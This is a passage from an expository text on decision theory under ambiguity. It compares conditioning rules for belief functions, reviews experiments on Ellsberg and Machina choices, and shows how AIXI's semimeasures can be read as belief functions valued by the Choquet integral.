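This makes sense when Bel measures strength of evidence. If a randomly coded message means "black or yellow", and an independent and reliable source adds "not yellow", together they mean "black". The second source provides no information about which code the sender used. In the urn, however, learning that the ball isn't yellow does affect how likely it is to have come from the black-or-yellow group. If most of those sixty balls are yellow, a ball that isn't yellow is probably red. Fagin and Halpern show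 that Dempster's rule adds the assumption that whatever selects the outcome within a focal set chooses one consistent with the new information whenever it can. For the urn, this amounts to assuming that all sixty balls are black. *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions (2021)* describes updating every distribution as the more conservative of the two methods. Here, updating every distribution leaves the probability of red anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

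### Why both methods overturn a choice

Before learning that the ball is not yellow, the cautious person has the usual Ellsberg preferences. They prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black-or-yellow to a bet on red-or-yellow. Once yellow is ruled out, the bet on black-or-yellow wins only if the ball is black, and the bet on red-or-yellow wins only if it is red.

| | Red | Black | Earlier preference that reverses |
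|---|---|---|---|
| Updating every distribution | 1/3 | 0 | Black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow |
| Dempster's rule | 1/3 | 2/3 | Red over black |

Black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow pay the same if the ball is yellow, so that payoff gave the person no reason to choose black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow that the news could have removed. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. A person who updates every distribution would choose black-or-yellow before any report, even though they would prefer red-or-yellow after the report "not yellow" and be indifferent after "yellow".

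The yellow payoff hedges the bet on black until the report removes the hedge, after which the unknown mix of black and yellow matters again.

A different formula can't solve this if it ignores the past. After "not yellow", both choices are between red and black, so such a formula must rank the two colours the same way in both, but the earlier preferences require opposite rankings. *Consequentialism* is the principle that payoffs in ruled-out states should no longer matter. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, conclude that accounting for ambiguity aversion generally means giving up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Hill (2020) disputes this, arguing that standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better formalisation removes the conflict.

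### Dilation

Updating every distribution can widen the range of possible probabilities for an event, no matter which report arrives. This effect is called *dilation*.

Fagin and Halpern discuss a puzzle in which one of three prisoners, a, b and c, is chosen at random to be pardoned. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b. Let q be the probability that the jailer names b if a has the pardon, in which case either name would be true. The probability that a has the pardon was 1/3 before the jailer answered, and it is now q/(1 + q). Since nothing is known about q, this could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The range would have been the same if the jailer had named c.

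Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 after either answer. Someone who uses these values as prices could sell a bet on a's pardon for 1/3 before the jailer answers and buy it back for 1/2 afterward, a sure loss whatever the jailer says. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, find that updating every distribution avoids sure loss but is the method most prone to dilation.

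In their own example, two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a trial that assigns them treatments I and II at random. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2. Let r be the unknown probability that the patient on treatment I improves more. Oreta's chance of improving more is r if Oreta gets treatment I and 1 − r if Tang gets it. Random assignment averages these to 1/2 whatever r is, but once the assignment is known, Oreta's chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

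The investor with separate figures for Asia and Europe is in the same position. European sales are high with probability 1/2, but after any news about Asia this probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the investor doesn't know how sales in the two regions are related. Dilation reflects this existing gap in knowledge. It is harmless as a description of what the investor knows, but it causes trouble when combined with a decision rule that uses only the lowest value.

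Dempster's rule can have the opposite effect. Gong and Meng take an example from Andrew Gelman in which a boxer fights a wrestler and someone tosses a fair coin with no stated connection to the fight. We know nothing about who will win. A witness to both events then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule now replaces our total ignorance with a probability of exactly 1/2 that the boxer won, and it would do the same if the witness had reported the reverse.

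### Learning from total ignorance

Updating every distribution has another problem that matters more for a learning agent. Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that an agent that starts with all possible priors ends with all possible posteriors, if every hypothesis gives the data some probability. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 or 0.9. If the agent's prior probability that the coin is the 0.9 kind can be anything from 0 to 1, then its posterior probability can still be anything from 0 to 1 after a thousand heads in a row.

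Excluding the extreme priors solves this. If the prior probability of the 0.9 coin is at least 0.01, three heads multiply its odds by 9³ = 729 and raise its lower probability from 0.01 to about 0.88. So a worst-case agent can learn by this method, but only if it starts with some commitment about which hypotheses deserve weight.

### When news is unwelcome

An agent that expects to overturn its own plan has a reason to avoid information. Suppose the investor owns a contract that pays 1 if European sales are high, and can exchange it for a sure 0.4 after hearing the Asian figure. The contract is worth 1/2 now, but its lower expectation will be 0 after either Asian figure, so the investor will exchange it. An investor who foresees this would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the news. Similarly, a person about to choose between the urn bets on black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow would pay up to 1/3 to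 avoid learning whether the ball is yellow, since the news will make them switch from a bet worth 2/3 to one worth 1/3.

News can't hurt someone who chooses a complete plan in advance and follows it, because ignoring the news is one of the available plans. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) measures the value of information for someone who plans this way. With perfect information, the plan and the later choice don't conflict, because the best response to each state is the same under every distribution.

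Iskandar shows that information can even be worth more to a worst-case agent than to an agent with any one of the compatible distributions. Suppose someone must bet on black or on yellow in the urn example, where each bet has a lower expectation of 0. If they could learn the colour first, they would win whenever the ball isn't red, which has probability 2/3, so the information is worth 2/3. It is worth at most 1/3 to a person who holds one compatible distribution, because the better of the two bets already wins with probability 1/3 or more. This gap depends on the available options. If the person may toss a coin to choose the bet, they can guarantee 1/3 without the information, which is then worth only 1/3.

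### Committing to the plan

The simplest response to the reversals is to decide in advance what to do after each possible report and refuse to reconsider. This preserves both of the original urn choices, but it requires a way to commit to the plan. In Lim and Park's examples of how commitment fails in practice, a drug regulator publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug that satisfies it, and a researcher registers a flexible estimator but switches to a simpler one when the estimate is too noisy.

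They also prove that when a worst-case plan over all states has a *least favourable prior*, a distribution against which the plan is optimal, each later step of the plan is what a Bayesian with that prior would do. But the prior depends on the decision problem as well as the evidence. Someone who commits to the plan therefore acts on beliefs that they may not hold, and can ask, after seeing the data, whether those beliefs are at all reasonable.

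Lim and Park's own proposal applies to a person who can assign ordinary probabilities to the possible data but not to the underlying states. After seeing the data, this person may choose by any method, including the worst case over a range of plausible states. Beforehand, they average the values of their later choices over the possible data. The plan is consistent because they work backwards from those choices. In the urn example, though, the proposal would require a single probability for "not yellow", which can't be determined from the evidence.

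### Fitting the set to the order of news

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism by restricting the credal set. They call a set *rectangular* if it contains every distribution formed by combining one member's probabilities for the next reports with the probabilities conditional on each report from any other members, possibly a different one for each report. The worst-case expectation before the news can then be calculated by finding the worst-case expectation after each report and taking the worst-case expectation of these values over the reports.

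The core of Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular when the report is "yellow" or "not yellow". Across the core, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of red given "not yellow" also ranges from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must allow every combination of these two probabilities, so the probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1. In this enlarged set, a bet on black-or-yellow is worth 0 and a bet on red-or-yellow is worth 1/3. The person therefore prefers red-or-yellow from the start, and a report of "not yellow" does not reverse that preference.

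Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback in their own version of the urn. The enlarged set also conflicts with the person's knowledge that exactly thirty balls are red. It includes an urn with only red balls, and the value of a bet on red drops from 1/3 to 1/9. Epstein and Schneider hold that the set representing a person's preferences can be larger than the set of probability laws the person thinks possible, because it also reflects reasoning backwards from later choices.

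The right set also depends on what the decision maker will learn. If the first report is "red" or "not red", the original core is already rectangular and needs no enlargement. *Partially Identified Ambiguity (2026)* uses a result by Ellis to show how restrictive rectangularity is in statistics. If every parameter value allows all possible data, the prior set must contain a single prior for a set of joint distributions to be rectangular both for learning the data first and for learning the parameter first.

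The approach is much more attractive when the ambiguity arises step by step. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a random walk that moves up or down by 1 in each period. In each period, the probability of a move up can be anywhere between (1 − k)/2 and (1 + k)/2, whatever happened before. The natural credal set is then rectangular. An agent that faces an urn with a fixed but unknown composition is in a different situation, because the same composition governs several reports.

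### Letting the update depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original credal set and give up consequentialism. After the news, their decision-maker updates only some of the distributions, which must include at least one under which the chosen act is still optimal. In the version of their rule that keeps as many distributions as possible, someone who chose red over black keeps the urns with at most 30 black balls, and someone who chose black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow keeps those with at least 30. Both then stick to their original choices.

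Hanany and Klibanoff add another option to show that no single update can work for everyone, even though an urn with exactly 30 black balls would justify both original choices. In a version for this urn, the added act pays 0.6 if the ball isn't yellow and the same as the other bets if it is. Before the news, this act is worth 0.2 in the first choice and 0.6 in the second, so neither person picks it. To keep rejecting it after the news, the first person must give red a probability of at least 0.6, which means at most 20 black balls, while the second must give black a probability of at least 0.6, which means at least 45.

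They prove that every dynamically consistent update of this general kind must depend on the options that were available. Two people with the same evidence and the same news may therefore form different beliefs about the ball because they were offered different tickets. This is hard to accept if the credal set represents knowledge, but less troubling if it just describes how a person chooses.

### The infra-Bayesian update

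*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning agents that Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy set out in 2020, keeps track of the agent's plan as part of the update calculation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains the version used in its experimental agents. Each member of the set is a distribution multiplied by a scale factor, together with an *offset*, a number to add to the expected value. When the agent receives evidence, it keeps the part of each distribution that fits the evidence, without rescaling it, and adds the expected payoff from the ruled-out states to the offset.

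Take the choice between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow. For an urn in which black has probability λ, the agent keeps 1/3 on red and λ on black. Yellow had probability 2/3 − λ and would have paid 1, so the offset is 2/3 − λ. The two bets now have these values:

- Black: λ + (2/3 − λ) = 2/3 for every λ.
- Red: 1/3 + (2/3 − λ) = 1 − λ, which is lowest at 1/3.

The ranking is the same as before the news. In the choice between red and black, yellow would have paid nothing, so the offset is 0. Red is worth 1/3 and black is worth λ, which can be as low as 0, and this ranking is also unchanged. The method works in general because each new value is the old value of the whole plan, with the ruled-out part moved into the offset.

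The agent then subtracts a constant and rescales, so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change the ranking, but it shows a connection with other rules. The *product rule* in the table divides Bel(A and B) by Bel(B).

| Payoff on yellow | Red after the news | Black after the news | Rule that gives the same values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Dempster's rule |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Product rule |

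Dempster's rule therefore treats the ruled-out states as if they would have given the best outcome, and the product rule treats them as if they would have given the worst. Each rule keeps the plans that fit its assumption. The infra-Bayesian agent uses the payoffs its plan would have given in the states that didn't occur, so it needs to know those payoffs. With a single distribution, the offset is the same for every remaining act, and the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

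The value of 1 for red shows a drawback of consistency. After learning "not yellow", an agent whose plan paid nothing on yellow prefers a bet on red to a sure payoff of 0.99, even though the urn may contain sixty black balls and only thirty red. The agent still evaluates both options against the urn with no black balls, which was the worst urn for both before the news. Commitment, Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, and any other method that keeps the original worst-case plan lead to the same choice. Someone who wants protection against the worst case after the news would consider that choice reckless.

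### Petturiti and Vantaggi's axioms

Petturiti and Vantaggi (2022), in *Conditional decisions under objective and subjective ambiguity in Dempster-Shafer theory*, keep consequentialism and allow dynamic consistency to fail. They assume a person has a separate preference ranking for each event the person might learn has occurred. In each state, an act gives a lottery over sets of consequences, so both the states and the consequences can be ambiguous.

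For each event, the ranking satisfies Schmeidler's conditions for the Choquet integral. Another axiom turns complete monotonicity into a condition on preferences, which makes the capacity a belief function. Three axioms connect the rankings for different events:

- *Relevance*: given H, two acts with the same consequences throughout H are equally good.
- *Chain rule*: for events A inside B inside C, certain indifferences given B carry over to C.
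- *Scenario neutrality*: the news does not change the ranking of constant acts.

Under the remaining axioms, the person values each set of consequences using a pessimism index, as in Jaffray's theory, and the index may differ from set to set. Given an event H, the person ranks acts by the Choquet integral of these values with respect to a conditional belief function, which the theorem shows is unique. With finitely many consequences, the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient.

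The chain rule means that Bel(A given C) = Bel(A given B) × Bel(B given C). When Bel(H) is positive, this gives the product rule. So in Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red is worth 1 after we learn that the ball is not yellow, regardless of what the bet would have paid on yellow. For an optimist, who uses plausibilities instead, the corresponding axioms lead to Dempster's rule.

The theory also covers updating on an event that had belief 0. Petturiti and Vantaggi imagine an Italian insurer choosing investments after the 2021 lockdown, when vaccination has made another lockdown seem unexpected. Because one cannot divide by a belief of 0, the insurer's preferences given a lockdown determine a separate conditional belief function. This is useful because an event with belief 0 can still be quite plausible.

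Their counterexample to dynamic consistency doesn't need such events. It has three states, with Bel(1) = 0.2, Bel(2) = 0.2, Bel(1 or 2) = 0.4 and Bel(2 or 3) = 0.3. One act pays 1 in every state, and the other pays 2 in states 1 and 2 and nothing in state 3. Before the person learns anything, the second act is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so they choose the sure 1. If they then learn that the state is 1, the second act is worth 2. If they learn that it is 2 or 3, the second act is worth 2 × (0.2/0.3), or about 1.33. Either report would therefore make them prefer the act they rejected.

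## Choices people make in experiments

Denœux separates three ways to judge a decision rule: whether it describes what people do, whether it is sound in theory, and whether it helps people decide better. Arguments from axioms address theoretical soundness. Denœux concludes that very little is known about how well belief functions describe human choice. Most of the relevant experiments test broader theories, such as Choquet and maxmin expected utility, and apply to belief functions because they use urns with known masses.

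### The Ellsberg choices

In Ellsberg's urn, the typical person prefers betting on red to black, but prefers betting on black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. If this person gives black a single probability b, preferring red to black requires b < 1/3. Red-or-yellow wins with probability 1 − b and black-or-yellow wins with probability 2/3, so preferring black-or-yellow requires b > 1/3. No value of b satisfies both conditions, but the lower expectations fit both choices.

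Aerts, Geriente et al. (2017) put both choices to 200 colleagues and friends in *Testing Ambiguity and Machina Preferences Within a Quantum-theoretic Framework for Decision-making*. Of these, 125 chose the typical pattern and only 6 chose the opposite, black and red-or-yellow. Participants could not say that they were indifferent. Someone who thinks black and yellow equally likely has no reason to prefer either bet in either choice, so they might use the known number of balls as a tie-breaker and look ambiguity averse without being so.

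In *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, Oechssler and Roomets (2014) surveyed 40 Ellsberg experiments. The share of ambiguity-averse participants ranged from 8% to 93%, with a mean of 56.6% overall and 51.2% in the studies that checked for a strict preference. In one version of their own experiment, the urn held 9 green marbles and 21 that were blue or yellow. Splitting the 21 equally gives blue and yellow 10.5 each, so a person who still bets on green gives up some chance of winning to know the odds. Overall, they classed about 40% of their participants as ambiguity-averse, while about 25% made ambiguity-seeking choices.

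Oechssler and Roomets also found a flaw in asking one person for both choices. If both bets pay out on the same ball, the typical pair of bets, red and black-or-yellow, pays exactly 1 in total whatever the colour, and so does the opposite pair, black and red-or-yellow. Someone who considers the two choices together and judges them by their worst case is therefore indifferent between the pairs. They show that the problem can remain even if the experimenter draws a separate ball for each bet and pays only one of the bets, picked at random. Such experiments can miss cautious people, so Oechssler and Roomets asked each participant for a single choice.

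Participants may also suspect a trick. To prevent this, Oechssler and Roomets had participants hammer nails into a board, then dropped balls through the nails to determine how many marbles would be blue or yellow. Nobody could know the result in advance, yet ambiguity aversion was about as common as with an ordinary urn. By contrast, Chen reports in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that participants preferred the ambiguous bet once nobody else knew the probabilities either. It is therefore unclear how much ambiguity aversion comes from a reluctance to bet against someone better informed.

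Some of the pattern may come from a dislike of unknown odds as such, rather than from worst-case caution. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, 55% of a representative US sample of 708 people preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had the larger chance of winning. The worst-case, Hurwicz and pignistic rules all favour the ambiguous bet, because it has the higher expectation under every compatible distribution. People who reject it may do so because its odds are unknown. If so, they would also choose red and black-or-yellow in Ellsberg's urn, and the worst-case rule would predict those choices correctly but for the wrong reason.

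### Unlikely gains and losses

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, found the usual ambiguity aversion for gains of moderate likelihood, but mostly neutrality or ambiguity seeking when the bets involved losses or lower likelihoods. Their working paper, based on more than 500 participants, concludes that aversion is "the exception, not the rule". Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, instead call it ubiquitous in the real world.

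The worst-case rule can't explain ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains. If an urn has ten colours in unknown proportions, a bet on one colour has a lower expectation of 0, so the rule ranks it below a bet with a known 1/10 chance of winning. The Hurwicz rule with a pessimism index of 0.7 values the urn bet at 0.3 and the known bet at 0.1. If the urn has only two colours, the urn bet is still worth 0.3, but the known bet is now worth 0.5. The same index therefore gives ambiguity aversion at even odds and ambiguity seeking at long odds.

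Choices involving losses are harder to fit. Suppose a person loses 1 if a named colour is drawn from the two-colour urn. With an index of 0.7, this prospect is worth −0.7, against −0.5 for a known even chance of the same loss, so the rule predicts ambiguity aversion where Kocher and colleagues found neutrality or seeking. Jaffray's theory can fit this result because it lets the index depend on the consequences and so be 1/2 or less for losses. But each additional index is another number to fit, so the theory rules out fewer patterns of choice.

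### Machina's reflection example

Each of Ellsberg's bets has only two outcomes. Dillenberger and Segal (2015) explain that this is a limitation because, with three prizes, a person may mind ambiguity between the best and middle prizes less than ambiguity between the middle and worst. In 2009 the economist Mark Machina devised examples with more than two outcomes. In his reflection example, half the balls in an urn have colour 1 or 2 and half have colour 3 or 4, with unknown proportions within each half. The mass is 1/2 on {1, 2} and 1/2 on {3, 4}. Payoffs are in thousands.

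| Act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| g2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| g3 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| g4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The first choice is between g1 and g2. Both acts have worst payoffs of 4 and 0 in the two halves, so both have a lower expectation of ½(4) + ½(0) = 2. The best payoffs are 8 and 4 for g1, and 4 and 8 for g2, so both have an upper expectation of 6. The worst-case rule therefore predicts indifference, as does the Hurwicz rule at any constant index. Curvature in the utility function doesn't change this, because the same utilities enter the sums for both acts.

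Yet g1 and g2 differ in a way that a person could reasonably care about. With g2, the first half of the urn pays a sure 4 and all the ambiguity is in the second half, where the payoff is 8 or 0. With g1, both halves are ambiguous, but the possible payoffs in each differ by only 4.

The second choice, between g3 and g4, shows that changing the capacity doesn't help. For any capacity v, the Choquet integrals are:

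- g1: 4v(1, 2 or 3) + 4v(2)
- g2: 4v(1, 2 or 3) + 4v(3)
- g3: 4v(2, 3 or 4) + 4v(2)
- g4: 4v(2, 3 or 4) + 4v(3)

Someone who prefers g1 to g2 must have v(2) > v(3), and so must prefer g3 to g4. But reversing the order of the colours turns g1 into g4 and g2 into g3. The evidence about the two halves is the same, so someone who prefers g1 to g2 because of how it spreads the ambiguity should prefer g4 to g3, and only indifference satisfies both requirements.

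L'Haridon and Placido (2008), in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, tested this prediction and found that over 70% of participants violated it. Aerts, Haven and Sozzo (2016), in *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework*, report the counts for the 94 students, who chose between bets on an urn of 20 balls with prizes of 0, 25 and 50. In the two choices, 44 students picked the act that confines the ambiguity to one half of the urn both times, and 24 picked the act that spreads it both times. The choices of these 68 students (72%) contradict the Choquet integral. In a second version with prizes of 25, 50 and 75, the number rose to 80 (85%). If all the students had been indifferent and picked at random, about 47 would have shown such a pattern, so chance is a poor explanation.

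The 2017 study of 200 people also included the reflection example, and Aerts and colleagues report that it did not confirm the earlier result. In the version with prizes of 0, 25 and 50, they found no clear majority in the second choice and took participants to be indifferent on average. But an average can hide opposite preferences, and in that version 64 people chose the confined ambiguity both times while 59 chose the spread both times. The choices of these 123 people, 61.5% of the participants, contradicted the Choquet integral, as did those of 65% in the other version. Both figures are lower than L'Haridon and Placido's but well above the 50% expected from random choice.

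### What the example rules out

*Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido, 2011) shows that Machina's examples also count against four other theories. The first two are maxmin expected utility and its version with a pessimism index. The third, variational preferences, includes every distribution but penalizes the less plausible ones. The fourth, the smooth model, puts probabilities on the distributions themselves and gives extra weight to those under which the act does badly.

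The trouble reaches ambiguity aversion itself. Let colour 2 have probability t and colour 3 probability s. If the payoffs are utilities, g2 has an expected value of 2 + 8s, g3 has 2 + 8t, and g1 has 2 + 4t + 4s, which is their average. So g1 has the same expected value as an equal mixture of g2 and g3 under every compatible distribution. By symmetry g2 and g3 are equally good, and ambiguity aversion then makes their mixture, and hence g1, at least as good as g2. The largest group of L'Haridon and Placido's students chose the other way. (Strictly, this requires the middle prize to lie halfway between the others in utility.)

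Jaffray's theory can account for these students' choices if the index varies between pairs. If the index is 0.6 for {0, 4} and {4, 8}, those pairs are worth 1.6 and 5.6, and g1 is worth 3.6. If the index for {0, 8} is 0.5, that pair is worth 4, and so is g2. g4 and g3 are also worth 3.6 and 4, because reversing the colours doesn't change the masses on payoffs. A person with these indices chooses the confined ambiguity both times. If the index for {0, 8} is 0.7 instead, g2 falls to 3.2 and the person chooses the spread ambiguity both times. The example therefore counts against the Choquet integral and the constant index, but not against the mass function as a description of the evidence.

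### Several rules on the same choices

Machina's other example, called 50–51, lets researchers compare rules that give definite predictions. An urn holds 50 balls that are red or yellow and 51 that are black or green.

| Act | Red | Yellow | Black | Green | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 202 | 202 | 101 | 101 | 151 | 151 |
| h2 | 202 | 101 | 202 | 101 | 101 | 202 |
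| h3 | 303 | 202 | 101 | 0 | 100 | 201 |
| h4 | 303 | 101 | 202 | 0 | 50 | 252 |

Machina conjectured that people would choose h1 over h2, because they would value known odds more than the 51st ball, but h4 over h3, because both are ambiguous and h4 benefits from the extra ball. The worst-case rule picks h1 and h3, each by a margin of 50. At a constant index α, both margins are 50α − 51(1 − α), so a person who chooses h1 must also choose h3. *Randomization and ambiguity perception (2025)* shows that Machina's conjecture conflicts with all preferences that satisfy certainty-independence, the axiom about mixtures with constant acts, and offers a model that can fit the conjecture.

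Aerts and colleagues gave this example to the same 200 people. They count the result as a confirmation, because 116 people chose h1 and 126 chose h4. But only 59 people chose both. The most common pair was h2 and h4, chosen by 67 people, which is what equal division of the masses predicts. Their counts make it possible to see how many people's choices agree with each rule:

| Rule | Ellsberg's urn | 50–51 example | Expected from random choice |
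|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 125 | 57 | 50 |
| Hurwicz, any constant index | 131 | 124 | 100 |
| Expected utility, any single distribution | 69 | 124 | 100 |

The worst-case rule fits choices on Ellsberg's urn well but does hardly better than chance on the other test. The Hurwicz rule seems to fit both, but only if people can have different indices in the two tests. The 125 people with the typical Ellsberg pattern need an index of at least 1/2. Any index above about 0.505 requires h1 and h3, which only 57 people chose. So at least 68 of the 125 fit no constant index outside the range from 0.5 to about 0.505.

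Aerts and colleagues conclude that none of the established theories explains all their results, and they fit a model that uses the mathematics of quantum probability. For Ellsberg's urn, the model implies that people act as if there were about 23 black balls when they compare red with black, and about 37 when they compare the other two bets. The model can fit a separate distribution to each choice, so its close match to the data is weak evidence for it.

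*Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion* uses a later example of Machina's, with three outcomes and a single source of ambiguity. Four theories predict that people will be indifferent in this example, but participants were not. The paper attributes their choices to a combination of treating ambiguity as a multi-stage lottery and disliking disappointing outcomes.

### From what people choose to what they should choose

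A majority can make a bad choice. In the two-ball experiment, 55% of participants turned down a better chance of winning, which gives nobody a reason to do the same. Knowing that a choice is common also doesn't tell us what justifies it. Chen points out that avoiding bets against a better-informed party is sensible. If people choose red for this reason, their choice doesn't support caution about an urn that a machine has filled.

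Experiments are more relevant to arguments that rest on what reasonable people accept, such as Schmeidler's case against the sure-thing principle or any defence of comonotonic independence as an obvious requirement. L'Haridon and Placido's result weakens such a defence, though a defender can reply that the students would change their minds if someone showed them that their choices conflict with comonotonic independence.

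Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried such a procedure with 596 Cornell students. The students made hypothetical choices about retirement investments, saw where their choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility, and could then revise them. On average, the revised choices agreed better with almost all the axioms. The investments had known odds, so the result doesn't show whether people would also give up the Ellsberg choices. Ellsberg choices that people kept after hearing the sure-thing argument would be better evidence for Schmeidler's view than the choices of people who had never considered it.

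An adviser who accepts Jaffray's theory and wants to apply a client's own attitude to ambiguity would need only one indifference question if the client's index were constant. The reflection example suggests that for many people it isn't, so the adviser would have to ask about the particular gains and losses at stake.

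## A universal learning agent that uses the Choquet integral

The decision-makers considered so far start from a description of the evidence, such as the number of red balls in an urn, but a learning agent has to form its beliefs from experience. In a leading mathematical theory of such agents, the probabilities an agent assigns can add up to less than one, and people disagree about what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat it as ignorance and use the Choquet integral to value it.

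### AIXI

The theory concerns an ideal agent called AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) places it at the top of a scale of machine intelligence, as a reference point for thinking about real systems.

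At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a *percept*, made up of an observation and a reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the *history*. The agent's goal is a high total reward, where the reward at step t is multiplied by a discount. The discounts have a finite sum, so rewards in the distant future add little to the total.

AIXI doesn't know what environment it is in. It considers every environment that a probabilistic computer program can generate and gives each one a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The weighted average of these environments is the *universal mixture*. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule moves weight to the environments that gave them higher probability, and AIXI follows the plan with the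 highest expected reward under the mixture.

### Why some probability is missing

Some of these programs print a finite number of percepts, such as a hundred, and then run forever without printing another. The probability such a program gives to a history can then be greater than the total probability it gives to that history's possible next steps.

A *semimeasure* ν allows for this. It gives every finite sequence x a number ν(x), the probability that the full sequence begins with x, and requires only that

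ν(x) ≥ the sum of ν(xa) over all possible next symbols a.

The difference between the two sides is the *semimeasure loss* L(x), the probability missing after x. An ordinary probability distribution has a loss of 0 for every x.

Suppose a program reports on a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn. It first reports "red" with probability 1/3 or "not red" with probability 2/3, and should then report the exact colour. The program continues if the ball is red, but prints nothing more if it isn't. Then ν(not red) = 2/3, but "not red, then black" and "not red, then yellow" both get 0, so the loss after "not red" is 2/3.

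No algorithm can identify every program that might stop, so we can't take the simpler approach of throwing them all out. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains the underlying obstacle with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable method could eventually learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. We could run it and, at each step, choose a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the method never learns to predict it. A mixture of all computable probability distributions is therefore not computable itself.

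Semimeasures partly avoid this problem. A program can list all the semimeasures that some computation can approximate from below, and their mixture is another semimeasure of the same kind. But the mixture also has missing probability. For any history, some program reproduces it and then stops, so AIXI's beliefs leave some probability unassigned after every history.

### Death or ignorance

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so it can't act again if no percept comes. A semimeasure is then an ordinary distribution over sequences that may end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same interpretation, in which the loss after x is the probability that the sequence is exactly x.

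Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to say that the sequence continues but the program does not predict how. They know of no strong argument that the loss of probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. An agent whose sensors were destroyed might well predict an endless run of blank observations, with no probability missing.

Sterkenburg doubts both readings and regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for getting a universal mixture. He asks why the end of the world, if it is a real possibility, shouldn't be encoded in the sequence like everything else in the theory. This is a good objection to treating every gap as a death, but a weaker one to the ignorance reading, which takes the gap to be a failure of the predictor rather than an event in the world.

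The ignorance reading turns a semimeasure into a belief function. Wyeth and Hutter first prove that a semimeasure determines exactly one probability distribution P over finite and infinite histories together, with P(x) = L(x) for every finite history x. They then extend the semimeasure to sets S of infinite histories:

ν(S) = P(S) + the sum of L(x) over all finite histories x whose continuations all lie in S.

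This has the form of a belief function. The set of all continuations of x is a focal set with mass L(x), and ν(S) is the sum of the masses of the focal sets inside S. P(S) is the ordinary probability of the complete histories in S, which corresponds to the mass on single states in a finite problem. In the urn example, the 2/3 missing after "not red" is the mass on "black or yellow".

Wyeth and Hutter also give an example in which half of the probability is missing before the first symbol and the other half is spread evenly over all sequences of 0s and 1s. This is the contaminated model with e = 1/2, in which the agent half trusts a uniform distribution.

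Not every belief function can arise this way, because the sets of continuations of any two finite histories are either nested (if one history is the beginning of the other) or disjoint (if they have diverged). The order of the percepts also matters. If the program first reported "yellow" or "not yellow", no finite history would have exactly "black or yellow" as its continuations, so no semimeasure of this kind could represent the urn.

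### The worst continuation

The Choquet integral for a belief function averages the worst values in the focal sets, so it treats the missing probability after x as if the worst possible continuation of x will happen. Wyeth and Hutter state as a lemma that the Choquet integral of a non-negative utility function equals its ordinary expected value under P if each finite history is assigned the lowest utility among its infinite continuations. They note that this also follows from Gilboa and Schmeidler's additive representation of capacities.

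The usual, simpler value of a plan in AIXI's theory is the sum of its possible rewards, each multiplied by its discount and by the probability of reaching the point in the history where it occurs. If the history stops, the agent keeps the rewards it has already earned and gets nothing more.

The main theorem is that the Choquet integral of the discounted reward equals this usual value when there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, and one of them is 0. Under these conditions, the worst continuation of any history gives a reward of 0 forever, so assuming the worst adds nothing to the rewards already earned, and neither does assuming that the agent dies. Without being designed to, AIXI was in effect already using the worst-case rule.

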